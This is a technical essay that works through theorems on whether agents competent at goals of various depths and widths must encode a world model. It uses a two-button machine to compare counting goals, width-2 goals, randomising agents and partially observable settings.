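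Could a myopic agent's choices reveal p if the environment contained a wheel? Add a blue button to the machine. When the machine is idle, blue sends it to one of 100 numbered slots, each with probability 0.01. From any slot, every button returns it to idle. Now give the agent this goal:

next: open, or any slot from 1 to 25

Green succeeds with probability 0.3, blue with probability 0.25 and red with probability 0, so an optimal agent presses green. If the goal includes slots 1 to 35 instead, the agent presses blue. The observer varies the number of slots and finds that the agent presses green at 29 and blue at 31, so p lies between 0.29 and 0.31. All these goals are myopic in the sense of Theorem 2.

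This does not contradict the theorem, because the observer has to know in advance that the wheel is fair and that green never leads to a slot. These are facts about transition probabilities, and Theorem 2 applies to the enlarged machine too, so the observer cannot learn them from the agent's policy. One-step choices can reveal unknown transition probabilities, but only if the observer already knows some others. Repeated trials require no such outside information because they generate thresholds at known values of p.

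Changing the environment could also provide known odds. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that performs well across a family of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. In those results, the agent is told which version of the environment it faces. Suppose an experimenter could set red's chance of opening the idle machine to any known value q. An agent that remained optimal for "next: open" at every q would press green when p exceeded q and red when q exceeded p. Even a myopic agent with a fixed goal would then need a numerical value for p.

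### Where the boundary lies

Richens and colleagues conclude that world models become necessary only for goals with several sub-goals and horizons of more than one step. A goal can have a long horizon but only one sub-goal. For example, "eventually: open" may take thousands of steps, but a good agent achieves it with probability 1 as long as p is above 0. A long horizon therefore does not guarantee that the size of p matters.

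In the other direction, a goal with two sub-goals can reveal a magnitude within a single step. Return to buttons A and B, which give heads with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and consider this goal:

⟨now: press A; next: heads⟩ or ⟨now: press B; next: tails⟩

This goal has depth 2, but the next state determines whether it is met. A succeeds with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8, so an optimal agent presses A. This shows that A's chance of heads is at least B's chance of tails, and the agent's choice on "next: heads" already showed that it is at least B's chance of heads. One of B's two chances must be at least one half because they add up to 1, so A's chance of heads must be at least one half too. B's chance of heads could still be anything from 0 to 1.

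This example is again an inference from the definitions, and it does not extend to every environment. In the original two-button machine, goals of this kind given in the idle state place no bound on p, because red always leaves the machine idle, so it provides no intermediate probability for comparison. Theorem 1 does not supply a bound at depth 2, because its proof needs at least one complete trial.

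With the myopic goals of Theorem 2, the agent chooses the action most likely to produce a given outcome. With the depth-2 goal, it compares different outcomes of different actions, and its choice sometimes reveals how large a transition probability is. From depth 3 onwards, the agent can also bet for or against a result of the same action, which bounds any transition probability in any environment that the theorem covers. The minimum depth therefore depends on which comparisons the goals allow and how accurate the model must be. One trial is enough for an error of 0.25, while an error of 0.05 requires about ten trials from an optimal agent if the observer uses the thresholds directly.

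## Can the agent be competent at fewer and simpler goals?

Counting goals join a very large number of alternatives, but in February 2026 Cifuentes proved that two are enough. Theorem 4 concerns a deterministic agent that meets its failure rate on every goal of width 2 up to a certain depth. If the agent is optimal up to depth 2n + 1, its choices determine each transition probability with an error of at most a constant times (log n)/n. If its failure rate is merely below one half, competence up to depth 6n + 1 gives a bound of the same order.

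### A bet on two runs

The agent again bets on its own trials, which are green presses in the idle state. Starting from the open state, it can choose either of these:

- press green now, and then open the machine in each of the next r trials;
- press red now, and then fail to open it in each of the next s trials.

Each alternative is a single list, because a run of identical outcomes can happen in only one order. As before, a good agent can always return to idle but cannot improve the odds of a trial. Its best chance of success is therefore pʳ if it presses green and (1 − p)ˢ if it presses red.

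Suppose the observer fixes s at 10 and raises r one step at a time. With p = 0.3 the chances are:

| r | r openings in a row (green) | Ten failures in a row (red) | Better first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.0282 | green |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.0282 | green |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.0282 | red |
| 4 | 0.0081 | 0.0282 | red |

An optimal agent switches from green at r = 2 to red at r = 3. From the green press, the observer can infer that p² is at least (1 − p)¹⁰, so p is at least about 0.245. The red press shows that p³ is at most (1 − p)¹⁰, so p is at most about 0.302.

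This method does not work with goals of width 1. Such a goal is a single list that specifies the outcome of every trial, so the agent has no alternatives to choose between, and its best strategy is the same whatever the value of p.

### Calculating p from the switch

For the general case, Cifuentes takes logarithms. The inequality pʳ ≥ (1 − p)ˢ is equivalent to r/s ≤ α, where

α = log(1 − p) / log p

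The inequality reverses because log p is negative. As p rises from 0 to one half, α rises steadily from 0 to 1, so each value of α corresponds to one value of p. The switch places α between two neighbouring fractions that are 1/s apart. In the example, these fractions are 0.2 and 0.3, and the true value of α is 0.296. Converting both fractions back into probabilities gives the range for p.

The proof needs two preliminary questions. The observer begins with r = s = 1, a choice between one opening and one failure, which shows whether p is above or below one half. If p is above one half, the observer swaps the roles of openings and failures so as to always estimate the smaller probability.

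Next, the observer has the agent choose between one opening and n failures. If the agent prefers the n failures, then p ≤ (1 − p)ⁿ. Since (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e⁻ⁿᵖ, p must be below roughly (log n)/n, and Cifuentes estimates any such p as 0. The cut-off is about 0.165 for n = 10, 0.033 for n = 100 and 0.0052 for n = 1,000. With counting goals, an optimal agent's estimate is 0 only for p below about 0.067, 0.0069 and 0.0007 respectively.

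The logarithm in the error comes from rare transitions. For a fixed p above the cut-off, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For p = 0.3, a range of length 1/n for α becomes a range of length about 1/(2n) for p. The published bound is much looser because it has to cover the worst case. For an optimal agent it is 2 log(n + 1)/n, or 0.48 for n = 10, while the actual range in the example is 0.057 wide.

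Mixing openings and failures within a list would not remove the logarithm. If both lists contain an opening, for example, the factor p appears in both probabilities and cancels. Comparing any two fixed orders of up to n outcomes therefore reduces to comparing some pʳ with some (1 − p)ˢ, and no such comparison has a threshold below the cut-off.

The observer can gain precision elsewhere by varying s as well as r. An optimal agent offered two openings or seven failures compares 0.09 with 0.0824 and presses green, so p must be at least 0.295. Together with the red press at r = 3 and s = 10, this places p between 0.295 and 0.302. Cifuentes's proof instead fixes s at n.

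### Agents with a positive failure rate

An agent with failure rate δ may press green when that branch is somewhat worse. Its green press then shows only that pʳ ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − p)ˢ. After taking logarithms and rearranging, this becomes

r/s ≤ α + log(1/(1 − δ)) / (s × log(1/p))

The last term is the uncertainty due to δ, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/s. For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, it is about 0.58/s, which is less than one step of r for any s.

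The extra depth is necessary because an unreliable agent's answer to the opening question is less decisive. If the agent prefers one failure to one opening, the observer learns only that p is at most 1/(2 − δ), which is close to two thirds when δ is close to one half. At p = 2/3, α is about 2.7, so the observer may have to offer runs of up to 3n openings, with depth up to 6n + 1.

Cifuentes uses the restriction to δ below one half only in this step, and writes that the technique probably works for any δ. The arithmetic supports this for any fixed δ below 1. When δ = 0.9, the opening question limits p to 10/11 and α to about 25. The runs must be longer, but the error still has order (log n)/n.

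The constants in the published bound for these agents need correcting. The final expression divides the δ term by n one time too many, and an earlier step assumes that log(1/p) is at least 1, which is false for p above about 0.37. Neither mistake changes the order of the error.

### What has been weakened

The theorem assumes competence at a much smaller class of goals. Of the machine's roughly 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ composite goals of depth 2, only about 680 million have width 2, meaning they join exactly two different lists. The number of width-2 goals grows exponentially with depth, while the number of all composite goals grows doubly exponentially. Even so, an agent competent at every width-2 goal of depth 21 would have to handle about 4 × 10⁹⁵ goals.

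The proof uses almost as many goals as the original, since both need about n goals for each transition. Nayebi puts the original total at order n × |A| × |S|², where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. But each goal is much shorter, with two lists instead of 2ⁿ.

Whether that makes a goal easier depends on how the agent receives it. An agent that has to read every list could never finish reading a counting goal with 100 trials, but one that understands "at most 30 openings in 100 trials" doesn't need the lists. After pressing the first button, the agent behaves the same way for both kinds of goal, returning to idle and pressing green. Width therefore measures a goal's length in this particular logical language, and is a poor guide to how hard the goal is to carry out.

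Richens and colleagues had already used these goals in their 2025 paper, in a procedure called Algorithm 2. It starts with the same choice between one opening and one failure, then fixes the length of one run and varies the other. For the machine with n = 10, the agent would first press red at r = 3. Algorithm 2 would then solve p²·⁵ = (1 − p)¹⁰, using 2.5 as the midpoint between 2 and 3, and return an estimate of about 0.276. Richens and colleagues described Algorithm 2 as simpler to implement than Algorithm 1 but with weaker error bounds, and did not prove a rate for it. Cifuentes added a proof that this family of goals is enough and showed how quickly the error falls.

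Cifuentes calls Theorem 4 "a clear improvement over Theorem 1" partly because (log n)/n falls faster than 1/√n. But for an optimal agent, counting goals already give an error of order 1/n, so Theorem 4's rate is slower by a factor of log n. Its rate is an improvement only for agents with a fixed δ above 0, and it requires goals that are extremely hard to achieve.

### Goals that almost always fail

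On any counting goal, the two branches' chances of success add up to 1, so the better branch succeeds at least half the time. Two runs have no such guarantee. With s = 10 and r = 3, the best possible chance of success is 2.8 per cent. With s = 50, the agent switches at r = 15, where the best possible chance is about 2 in 100 million. The papers do not make this comparison, but it follows from the formulas for the two kinds of goal.

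The exact-count goals of Lu and colleagues lie in between. In these goals, the agent declares whether it will get exactly r openings or exactly r + 1. The table gives the figures for each kind of goal just after an optimal agent has switched, for p = 0.3. For the width-2 goals, "trials" means the length of the run of failures.

| Goal | Alternatives, 10 trials | Best chance, 10 trials | Alternatives, 100 trials | Best chance, 100 trials |
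|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1,024 | 0.65 | 10³⁰ | 0.55 |
| Exact count | 330 | 0.27 | 10²⁶ | 0.09 |
| Width 2 | 2 | 0.028 | 2 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Reducing the width has this effect whenever a goal fixes the outcome of every trial. At p = 0.3, any particular sequence of 100 outcomes has a probability of at most 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. A goal that accepts any of several such sequences would need to include at least 1.5 × 10¹⁵ of them for any agent to achieve it half the time.

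Competence at goals like these is demanding only because δ is a relative measure. In Nayebi's formula, the relative loss from a wrong first press is the difference between the two branches' chances of success, divided by the larger chance. If the agent presses green when s = 50 and r = 16, it loses about 76 per cent of the best possible chance of success, but the absolute loss is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.

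Suppose the agent only had to come within 0.01 of the best possible probability on every goal. Ten failures in a row have a chance of 0.0282, so at s = 10 the agent would still have to press red from r = 4 onwards. Thirteen failures in a row have a chance of 0.0097, so from s = 13 onwards the agent could press green for every r and stay within 0.01 of the best. The observer would then find no switch and would have no upper limit on p. With s = 50, always pressing green would be consistent with any p above about 0.09.

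The same rule barely weakens the bound for counting goals. The best chance of success on these goals is at least one half, so an absolute shortfall of 0.01 is a relative shortfall of at most 0.02. Theorem 1 then applies with δ = 0.02 at every depth. For 100 trials and p = 0.5, its bound rises only from 0.050 to 0.0505.

The agent in Theorem 4 is less general than the one in Theorem 1, but it must meet a stricter standard of optimality. For δ = 0.5 and s = 50, its success rate must be at least one in about 110 million attempts, and the best possible agent's rate is about one in 56 million. An observer would need about 170 million attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even the best agent succeed once.

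An agent is unlikely to learn the right first press from success and failure on such goals, because it would almost never succeed with either button. It could instead estimate p from single trials and calculate which run is more likely. The agents in Richens and colleagues' experiments did this. Each learned an explicit model from random actions and chose its first action by comparing the two powers of its own estimate, so very small probabilities caused it no difficulty.

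Longer runs did not keep improving the recovered model, however. For agents trained on 10,000 random steps, the mean error of Algorithm 2 fell from 0.066 at a maximum depth of 10 to 0.034 at 50. It was 0.031 at 200 and no lower at 600, probably because the observer was by then recovering the agents' own estimates, which were slightly wrong. These results show that an observer can use width-2 goals to extract a model from an agent that already calculates with one, but they provide less evidence that training on such goals would force an agent to acquire a model.

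### Why unreliable agents reveal more on these goals

The same strictness explains the faster rate for δ above 0. The table compares the possible switching points on counting goals with those on width-2 goals, again for p = 0.3. In the last column, s is 100 and the switching point is the first r at which the agent presses red.

| Failure rate δ | Counting goal, 100 trials | Width-2 goal, s = 100 |
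|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 28 to 32 | 30 or 31 |
| 0.9 | 24 to 36 | 28 to 32 |
| 0.99 | 20 to 41 | 26 to 34 |

At δ = 0.99, the width-2 goal gives an estimate between about 0.28 and 0.32, a far narrower range than the counting goal's.

Raising k by one in a counting goal moves only a little probability from one branch to the other, about 0.09 near k = 30, so the observer has to change k by several steps before one branch becomes twice as likely as the other. With m trials, the probability moved by each step is proportional to 1/√m, so the number of ambiguous values of k grows in proportion to √m. Dividing that number by m gives an error of order 1/√m.

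Raising r by one in a width-2 goal multiplies the chance of the green branch by 0.3, however long the runs are. An agent with δ = 0.5 can ignore a factor of two, which is less than one step in r. An agent with δ = 0.99 can ignore a factor of 100, which is just under four steps in either direction. As s grows, the number of ambiguous values of r stays about the same, so the error falls in proportion to 1/s.

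The two columns therefore describe agents of very different ability, even where δ is the same. On a counting goal, an agent with δ = 0.5 may take a branch with a 1/3 chance of success when the other has a 2/3 chance, so its probability of success falls short of the best possible by 1/3. On the width-2 goal with s = 100 and r = 30, this shortfall can be at most about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the observer instead allowed the same absolute shortfall on both kinds of goal, longer counting goals would keep improving the estimate, but longer width-2 goals would soon stop improving it.

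### How few goals are enough?

For moderate accuracy, short runs avoid most of this cost. The observer does not have to fix s at n, as the proof does. Suppose the aim is to estimate an unknown p with an error of at most 0.05, using an optimal agent. The observer needs goals whose thresholds divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces no longer than 0.1. These six width-2 goals cover the lower half:

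| Openings r | Failures s | Threshold for p | Lowest possible best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.188 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.276 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.346 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.430 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

Swapping openings and failures in the first five rows gives five more goals for the upper half, making 11 in total. The last column gives the best chance of success at the threshold, where that chance is lowest. A good agent can therefore achieve each of these goals about one time in ten or more, whatever the value of p. Ten counting goals with ten trials each would give the same accuracy, but the best chance of success would be at least one half and the maximum depth would be 21 instead of 45.

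High accuracy still requires goals that even the best agent would rarely achieve, and values of p just below one half are the hardest case. To keep the error within 0.01, the observer needs a threshold between 0.48 and 0.5. The shortest goal with such a threshold lets the agent choose between nine openings and ten failures, and its best chance of success can be as low as 0.0014. For an error of 0.001, the shortest suitable goal lets it choose between 87 openings and 88 failures, and its best chance can be as low as 5 × 10⁻²⁷.

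Neither Richens and colleagues nor Cifuentes proves how small a sufficient set of goals can be, but a simple count gives a minimum for either-or goals about one transition. Each such goal has one threshold, at which an optimal agent changes its choice. For an error of 0.05, the thresholds must divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces no longer than 0.1, which takes at least nine thresholds. The ten counting goals are therefore within one of the minimum, and no choice of r and s could reduce the 11 width-2 goals by more than two.

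This limit applies when the goals have to work for any value of p. In a fixed environment, an optimal agent's choices on two goals can be enough to estimate p for each transition, if one goal has a threshold slightly below p and the other has a threshold slightly above it. For the green button, the goals "two openings or seven failures" and "three openings or ten failures" place p between 0.295 and 0.302. At most 36 goals would bound all 18 of the machine's transition probabilities in this way, although very precise goals would again have low chances of success. However, someone who does not already know the probabilities cannot tell in advance which goals to choose.

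Lu and colleagues describe in general terms the goals that make this kind of inference possible. They call a set of goals specific to a transition if the best possible chance of success on each goal depends on that transition's probability and no other. Counting goals, exact-count goals and pairs of runs all have this property, so the observer can estimate one transition without knowing the rest. The construction by Lu and colleagues, like the earlier ones, uses at least n goals for each transition.

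Ordinary tasks rarely isolate a transition in this way. Richens and colleagues propose future work to find sets of simple "universal" tasks that would be enough to show that an agent has learned a world model, and they suggest that such tasks could be useful for training. Theorem 4 shows that a task in such a set can be as simple as a choice between two runs, but not that the tasks people usually train agents on include comparisons close enough to determine the probabilities. It also applies only to deterministic agents in fully observed environments. Cifuentes's separate results for agents that choose randomly and for environments with hidden states still use counting goals.

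## How often may the agent fail or choose at random?

The agents considered so far always press the same button when they face the same goal with the same history. Many trained agents do not. Nayebi points out that several widely used methods of reinforcement learning produce policies that give each action a probability, and Cifuentes proved a result that covers such agents, his Theorem 2. Suppose a randomising agent has a failure rate δ below one half on every goal of depth 2m + 1. An observer who knows how likely it is to press each button can then estimate every transition probability with

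|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For a fixed δ, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, as in the general bound for deterministic agents. As δ approaches one half, L grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

### Why the limit is one half

The proof uses counting goals, in which green commits the agent to at most k openings in m trials and red commits it to more than k. Suppose an agent chooses its first button by tossing a fair coin, then carries out that branch as well as possible. The two branches' chances of success add to 1, so the agent succeeds exactly half the time, whatever the values of p and k. No policy can have a success rate above 1, so the agent achieves at least half the best possible rate. Its failure rate is therefore at most one half on every counting goal, even though its choices contain no information about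 p.

With δ below one half, the agent can toss a coin only when the two branches have similar chances of success. A coin toss succeeds half the time, which is enough if the better branch's chance is at most 1/(2(1 − δ)), or two thirds when δ = 0.25. For p = 0.3 and ten trials, an agent with δ = 0.25 may toss a coin at k = 2 and k = 3, where the better branch has a chance of 0.617 and 0.650. At k = 1 and k = 4 that chance is about 0.85, so the agent must press the better button more often. Cifuentes's observer finds the last k at which the agent presses red at least as often as green, and divides it by m.

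A randomising agent with failure rate δ leaves the observer as uncertain as a deterministic agent with failure rate 2δ. Neither paper states this, but it follows from a formula of Nayebi's. He shows that an agent's relative shortfall on an either-or goal is the probability that it presses the worse button, multiplied by the shortfall it would have if it always pressed that button. If the agent presses the worse button at least half the time, always pressing it would therefore at most double the shortfall. Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues then holds for randomising agents with 1 − 2δ in place of 1 − δ, if the observer takes k\* to be the k immediately after the last one at which red is at least as likely as green.

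For p = 0.3 and 100 trials, the table compares the two bounds with the largest error that such an agent could cause in k\*/m.

| Failure rate δ | Largest possible error | Theorem 1 with 2δ | Cifuentes's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.069 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.065 | 0.085 |
| 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.145 | 0.126 |
| 0.495 | 0.11 | 0.458 | 0.180 |

Even at δ = 0.495, the agent's choices narrow p to between about 0.2 and 0.4. Cifuentes's bound is better close to the limit because it depends on δ through a logarithm.

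The theorem takes the agent's probabilities as given. An observer who sees only button presses has to estimate them by giving the agent the same goal many times from the same starting point. If the agent has a 60 per cent chance of pressing green each time, the observer needs about 65 repeats for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it press green more than half the time.

### Why deterministic agents can fail more often

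For deterministic agents, any δ below 1 is enough if the goals are deep enough. A deterministic agent must commit to one branch. As k moves away from the median number of openings, the ratio of the worse branch's chance of success to the better branch's falls towards zero. However small 1 − δ is, deep enough goals allow this ratio to fall below it on both sides of the median, and the agent then has to choose the better branch.

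The failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent's choices reveal. By this measure the coin tosser, with a δ of 0.5, is far more capable than the deterministic agent discussed earlier, which has a δ of 0.99. Yet with 100 trials, the deterministic agent's choices give p to within about 0.11, while the coin tosser's choices reveal nothing about p.

The guarantee for all randomising agents ends at a δ of one half, but a particular agent above that limit may still reveal a good deal, because it need not choose between the buttons with equal probability. Suppose its δ is 0.6 and it presses green nine times in ten on some goal. By Nayebi's formula, if green were the worse button, always pressing it would lose at most 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, of the best possible success. The green branch must then be at least a third as likely to succeed as the red one.

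### Would goals with more alternatives help?

Cifuentes writes that his proof needs δ below one half only because it relies on two-way goals. Goals with more alternatives might allow a higher δ, because a random choice among three guarantees only a third of the best possible success, and one among ten only a tenth. The papers do not pursue this idea, and the rest of this argument is an inference from their definitions.

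If the machine has a third button, the agent's first press can declare one of three results for 100 trials: at most 20 openings, 21 to 60, or more than 60. For p = 0.3, the middle result has a chance of about 0.98. An agent that picks a button at random succeeds a third of the time, which is not enough if δ = 0.6. To meet that failure rate, an agent must press the middle button with a probability of at least 0.39. It cannot give that much probability to all three buttons, so the observer can rule out at least one range for p. Goals with more than two options can therefore extract information from agents with δ above one half.

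An observer cannot determine p from the behaviour of an agent whose failure rate may be as high as one half. Suppose two machines differ only in p, which is 0.3 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Before its first press, an agent tosses a coin. On heads it follows the best policy for the first machine, and on tails the best policy for the second. Whichever machine it is using, it has an even chance of following the best policy for that machine, so it achieves at least half of the best possible success on every goal, of any depth and with any number of alternatives. Its failure rate is therefore at most one half on both machines. Because it behaves by the same rule on both, an observer could not work out which machine it is using, whatever goals the observer set.

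More generally, if one result is almost certain, the agent must declare it with probability roughly 1 − δ or more. The probabilities of its declarations add up to 1, so at most 1/(1 − δ) results can be declared with that probability. With δ = 0.6 the observer can narrow p down to two small ranges, and with δ = 0.9 to ten. A single range is certain to remain only if δ is below one half. Cifuentes's limit thus comes from randomisation itself, at least for an observer who wants one accurate value of p.

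### The comparison with primality tests

Cifuentes compares randomising agents with randomised algorithms. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a number is prime using random choices and some well-known facts about modular arithmetic. The AKS algorithm answers the same question without randomness, but it depends on a deeper theory of polynomials. His second example is deciding whether a polynomial in many variables is zero everywhere. Evaluating it at random points is easy, while the best deterministic methods exploit deeper properties and are less efficient. He finds it reasonable that a randomising agent should likewise need to understand less about its environment than a deterministic one.

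The comparison fits the coin tosser in that it does without knowledge a deterministic agent would need, but it doesn't hold for reliability. Repeating the Miller–Rabin test with fresh random numbers makes the chance of a wrong answer as small as anyone likes, so little reliability is lost. The agent gets only one first press for each goal, so it cannot improve its chances by repetition. Its chance of success is a weighted average of the chances of the two branches, so randomising never beats pressing the better button. Tossing a coin means the agent doesn't need to know p, but can reduce its chance of success to as little as half the best possible.

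### Agents that fail completely at some goals

Neither Theorem 1 nor Cifuentes's result gives a bound for an agent that fails completely at even one achievable goal, because its δ is 1. Richens and colleagues tested whether their procedure still worked on such agents.

They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each of several training lengths, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and recovered a model from each agent's choices on width-2 goals. At every training length and every depth, there were goals on which the agents' shortfall was total. The mean errors in the recovered transition probabilities were nevertheless modest:

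| Training steps | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 50 | Maximum depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.108 | 0.104 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

An agent can easily fail completely at a goal and still have a usable model. With 500 training steps, an agent tries each action in each state about five times. If a transition has probability 0.7, it has a 17 per cent chance of happening all five times, and the agent may then conclude that it always happens. Such an agent would bet on 50 successes in a row, which have a chance of about 2 in 100 million, rather than on a single failure, which has a chance of 0.3. Its shortfall on that goal is almost 100 per cent, although its estimate of the probability is wrong by only 0.3.

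More training reduced the error much more than deeper goals did. Between 500 and 10,000 steps, the error at depth 50 fell by a factor of 4.6, close to the factor of √20, or about 4.5, expected from 20 times as many observations. The size of the error also roughly matches sampling error, since 100 observations of an outcome with probability 0.2 give an average error of 0.03. Both results support the earlier explanation that the observer was recovering the agents' own slightly wrong estimates.

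Richens and colleagues report that the mean error fell in proportion to 1/√n, like the bound in Theorem 1. Here, n is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average shortfall to 4 per cent or less. This n measures the agent's ability, which rose with training, rather than the depth of the goals the observer chose to ask about. So the experiment does not confirm the theorem's mechanism, in which deeper goals require a more accurate model.

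Since all these agents had explicit models, the experiment cannot show whether a weak agent without a built-in model would acquire one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* provides some evidence. Its agents were trained without a model in Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, on only four goals for the fingertip's position. The experimenters varied the size of the agents' neural networks and extracted a model from each agent's Q-values. Agents with higher scores had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between score and model error. Policies trained inside models from higher-scoring agents also did better on unseen goals, with a correlation of 0.95.

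This suggests that the model degrades along with performance and does not vanish at some threshold. However, a rank correlation measures only how well the two orderings agree, and a larger network might improve both the score and the model without one requiring the other. The extraction also uses Q-values, so the result does not apply directly to an observer who sees only behaviour.

### A proof that starts from average performance

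Nayebi replaces the worst-case condition with an average. His Theorem 1 keeps the earlier assumptions about the environment and lets the agent randomise. An examiner draws a counting goal at random, with every transition and every k from 0 to m equally likely. The agent's relative shortfall, averaged over these draws, must be at most δ̄. The two-button machine with ten trials has 198 such goals, so failing completely at a few of them raises the average only slightly.

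Nayebi's observer also uses the answers for every k, whereas the procedures described above look for a single switch from red to green. It adds up the probability of a red press over every k, subtracts one half and divides by m, so no single answer can move the estimate by more than 1/m. In the earlier procedures, one bad answer can ruin the estimate. If an agent is optimal with 100 trials except that it presses green at k = 0, where it should press red, Algorithm 1 stops at once and the switching point gives an estimate of 0. Cifuentes's rule still works in this case, but a wrong red press at k = 99 would make its estimate 0.99. With Nayebi's method and p = 0.3, an optimal agent presses red 30 times, which gives 0.295, and the agent that fails at k = 0 presses red 29 times, which gives 0.285.

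To bound the error, Nayebi separates goals that are nearly ties from goals with a clear favourite. He calls the distance between the better branch's chance and one half the *margin*, and a goal has a clear favourite if its margin is at least γ, a cut-off he picks between 0 and one half. With γ = 0.25, the favourite has a chance of at least 0.75 and the other branch at most 0.25. An agent that always presses the wrong button on such a goal loses at least two thirds of the best possible chance of success. If δ̄ is 0.02, the agent can therefore be wrong in this way on at most about 3 per cent of all the goals.

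Near-ties cost the agent so little that he assumes it gets all of them wrong. There cannot be many, because the number of openings rarely strays far from its mean. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality shows that the number of near-ties grows only in proportion to √m. For p = 0.3 and 100 trials, the proof allows for up to 17 of them, although there are really only six. Adding the two kinds of error and dividing by m gives

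average error ≤ 2t × average of √( p(1 − p)/m ) + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/m

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √( (1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ) ). The averages run over all transitions. With γ = 0.25 the main terms are at most 1.73/√m + 1.5δ̄. If δ̄ is 0.02, they come to about 0.20 for 100 trials and 0.05 for 10,000.

The first term shrinks as the goals get deeper, but δ̄/c does not, and no better proof could remove it. Suppose an agent acts as if p were 0.25 when p is 0.3, and otherwise acts optimally. It chooses wrongly only when k lies between the two medians, which is about 5 per cent of the time at any depth, so its average shortfall on the goals for this transition stays at about 0.05 or less. Its choices are the same as those of an optimal agent on a machine with p = 0.25, so no method could recover 0.3 from them. The worst-case condition rules this agent out when the goals are deep, because the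 agent fails almost completely on some of them. Those failures barely raise the average shortfall, because they remain a small share of the total.

Cifuentes's result is still needed alongside Nayebi's. If an agent presses the better button with probability 0.6 on every goal, its worst-case δ is 0.4, so Cifuentes's observer, who asks only which button is more likely, can recover p with an error that vanishes as the goals get deeper. With 100 trials and p = 0.3, adding up the probabilities of a red press instead gives an estimate of 0.459. An observer could guard against both problems by counting the values of k at which the agent is more likely to press red than green. This count is 30 for this agent and 29 for the one that fails at k = 0. However, using the count doubles the δ̄ term in Nayebi's formula.

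### What a low average permits

Nayebi writes that constant policies can be enough for immediate control but fail once a task demands coordination over several steps. Even so, their average shortfall, as he measures it, is small. Suppose an agent always presses the button for "at most k openings" and makes the equivalent choice for every other transition. If a transition has probability p, this choice is wrong for about a fraction p of the values of k, so the average shortfall for that transition is roughly p. For each state and action, the probabilities of the next states add up to 1, so the shortfall averaged over every transition is about one divided by the number of states.

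That is a third for the two-button machine, but only 0.05 for an environment with 20 states and 0.001 for one with 1,000. The estimate recovered from this agent is 0 for every transition. The theorem still holds, because a model that assigns every event a probability of 0 also has an average error of one divided by the number of states. But with 1,000 states, an average shortfall of 0.001 and an average error of 0.001 are both compatible with complete ignorance. The theorem is informative only if δ̄ is well below one divided by the number of states. Nayebi excludes one-sided sets of tests like this one in his results on memory and hidden states, but not in this theorem.

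Even a much lower average allows large errors in a few places. The machine has 18 transition probabilities, so an average error of 0.02 could mean that one of them is wrong by 0.36 and the other 17 are exact.

Both problems shrink if the observer measures the agent's average shortfall separately for each transition. Nayebi proves the bound for one transition at a time and averages over transitions only at the end. An agent with a low average shortfall on the goals about green presses in the idle state must therefore reveal p for that transition, whatever it does elsewhere. The constant agent would have an average shortfall of about 0.3 on those goals, so the observer would detect its ignorance. This condition is stricter than a low overall average, but it still allows the agent to fail completely at some values of k.

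The average must also be over the right goals. If counting goals made up 1 per cent of a larger set of tasks, an agent could fail every counting goal and still have an average shortfall of only 0.01. Nayebi accepts that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. A good average score on ordinary tasks therefore guarantees a model of a given transition only if enough of the score depends on that transition.

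## What if the agent cannot see which state it is in?

An environment is *partially observable* if the agent's observations may not identify the state. Cifuentes defines such an environment by adding to a controlled Markov process a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent cannot see the history of states, so its policy responds to the history of observations and actions. In his example, an agent moving along a track usually sees its position, but at every step its sensor has a fixed chance of reporting only "fail".

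The two-button machine could become partially observable if a single lamp replaced its display. The lamp is lit when the machine is open and dark when it is idle or jammed. In the extreme case the machine has no display, and all three states look alike.

Cifuentes's Theorem 3 covers every such case, including the extreme one. If a randomising agent has a failure rate below one half on every goal of depth 2m + 1, its policy still determines every transition probability to within the same error bound as in a fully visible environment.

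### Pressing buttons at random

The proof again uses counting goals, in which the first press commits the agent to "at most k openings in m trials" or "more than k". In the original argument, the agent watches the state and steers the machine back to idle after each trial. An agent that cannot see the state cannot do this, so Cifuentes considers one that presses buttons at random after its first press. In a finite communicating environment, random presses eventually produce the required action in the required state, with probability 1, as many times as the goal demands. Each of those trials opens the machine with probability p, as before. Seeing the state could not improve these odds, so random pressing gives the best possible chance of success on either branch, and only the first press requires any information.

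Random pressing takes 3.7 presses per trial on average for the two-button machine, compared with two for an agent that can see the display. The goals have no deadline, so the delay is not penalised.

Cifuentes uses a randomising agent because a deterministic one that responds only to its current observation can get stuck. Without a display, such an agent would always press the same button. Always pressing green would eventually leave the machine permanently jammed, and always pressing red would never produce a trial. A deterministic agent with a memory can do better by alternating red and green, which gives one trial every two presses because red always leaves this machine idle.

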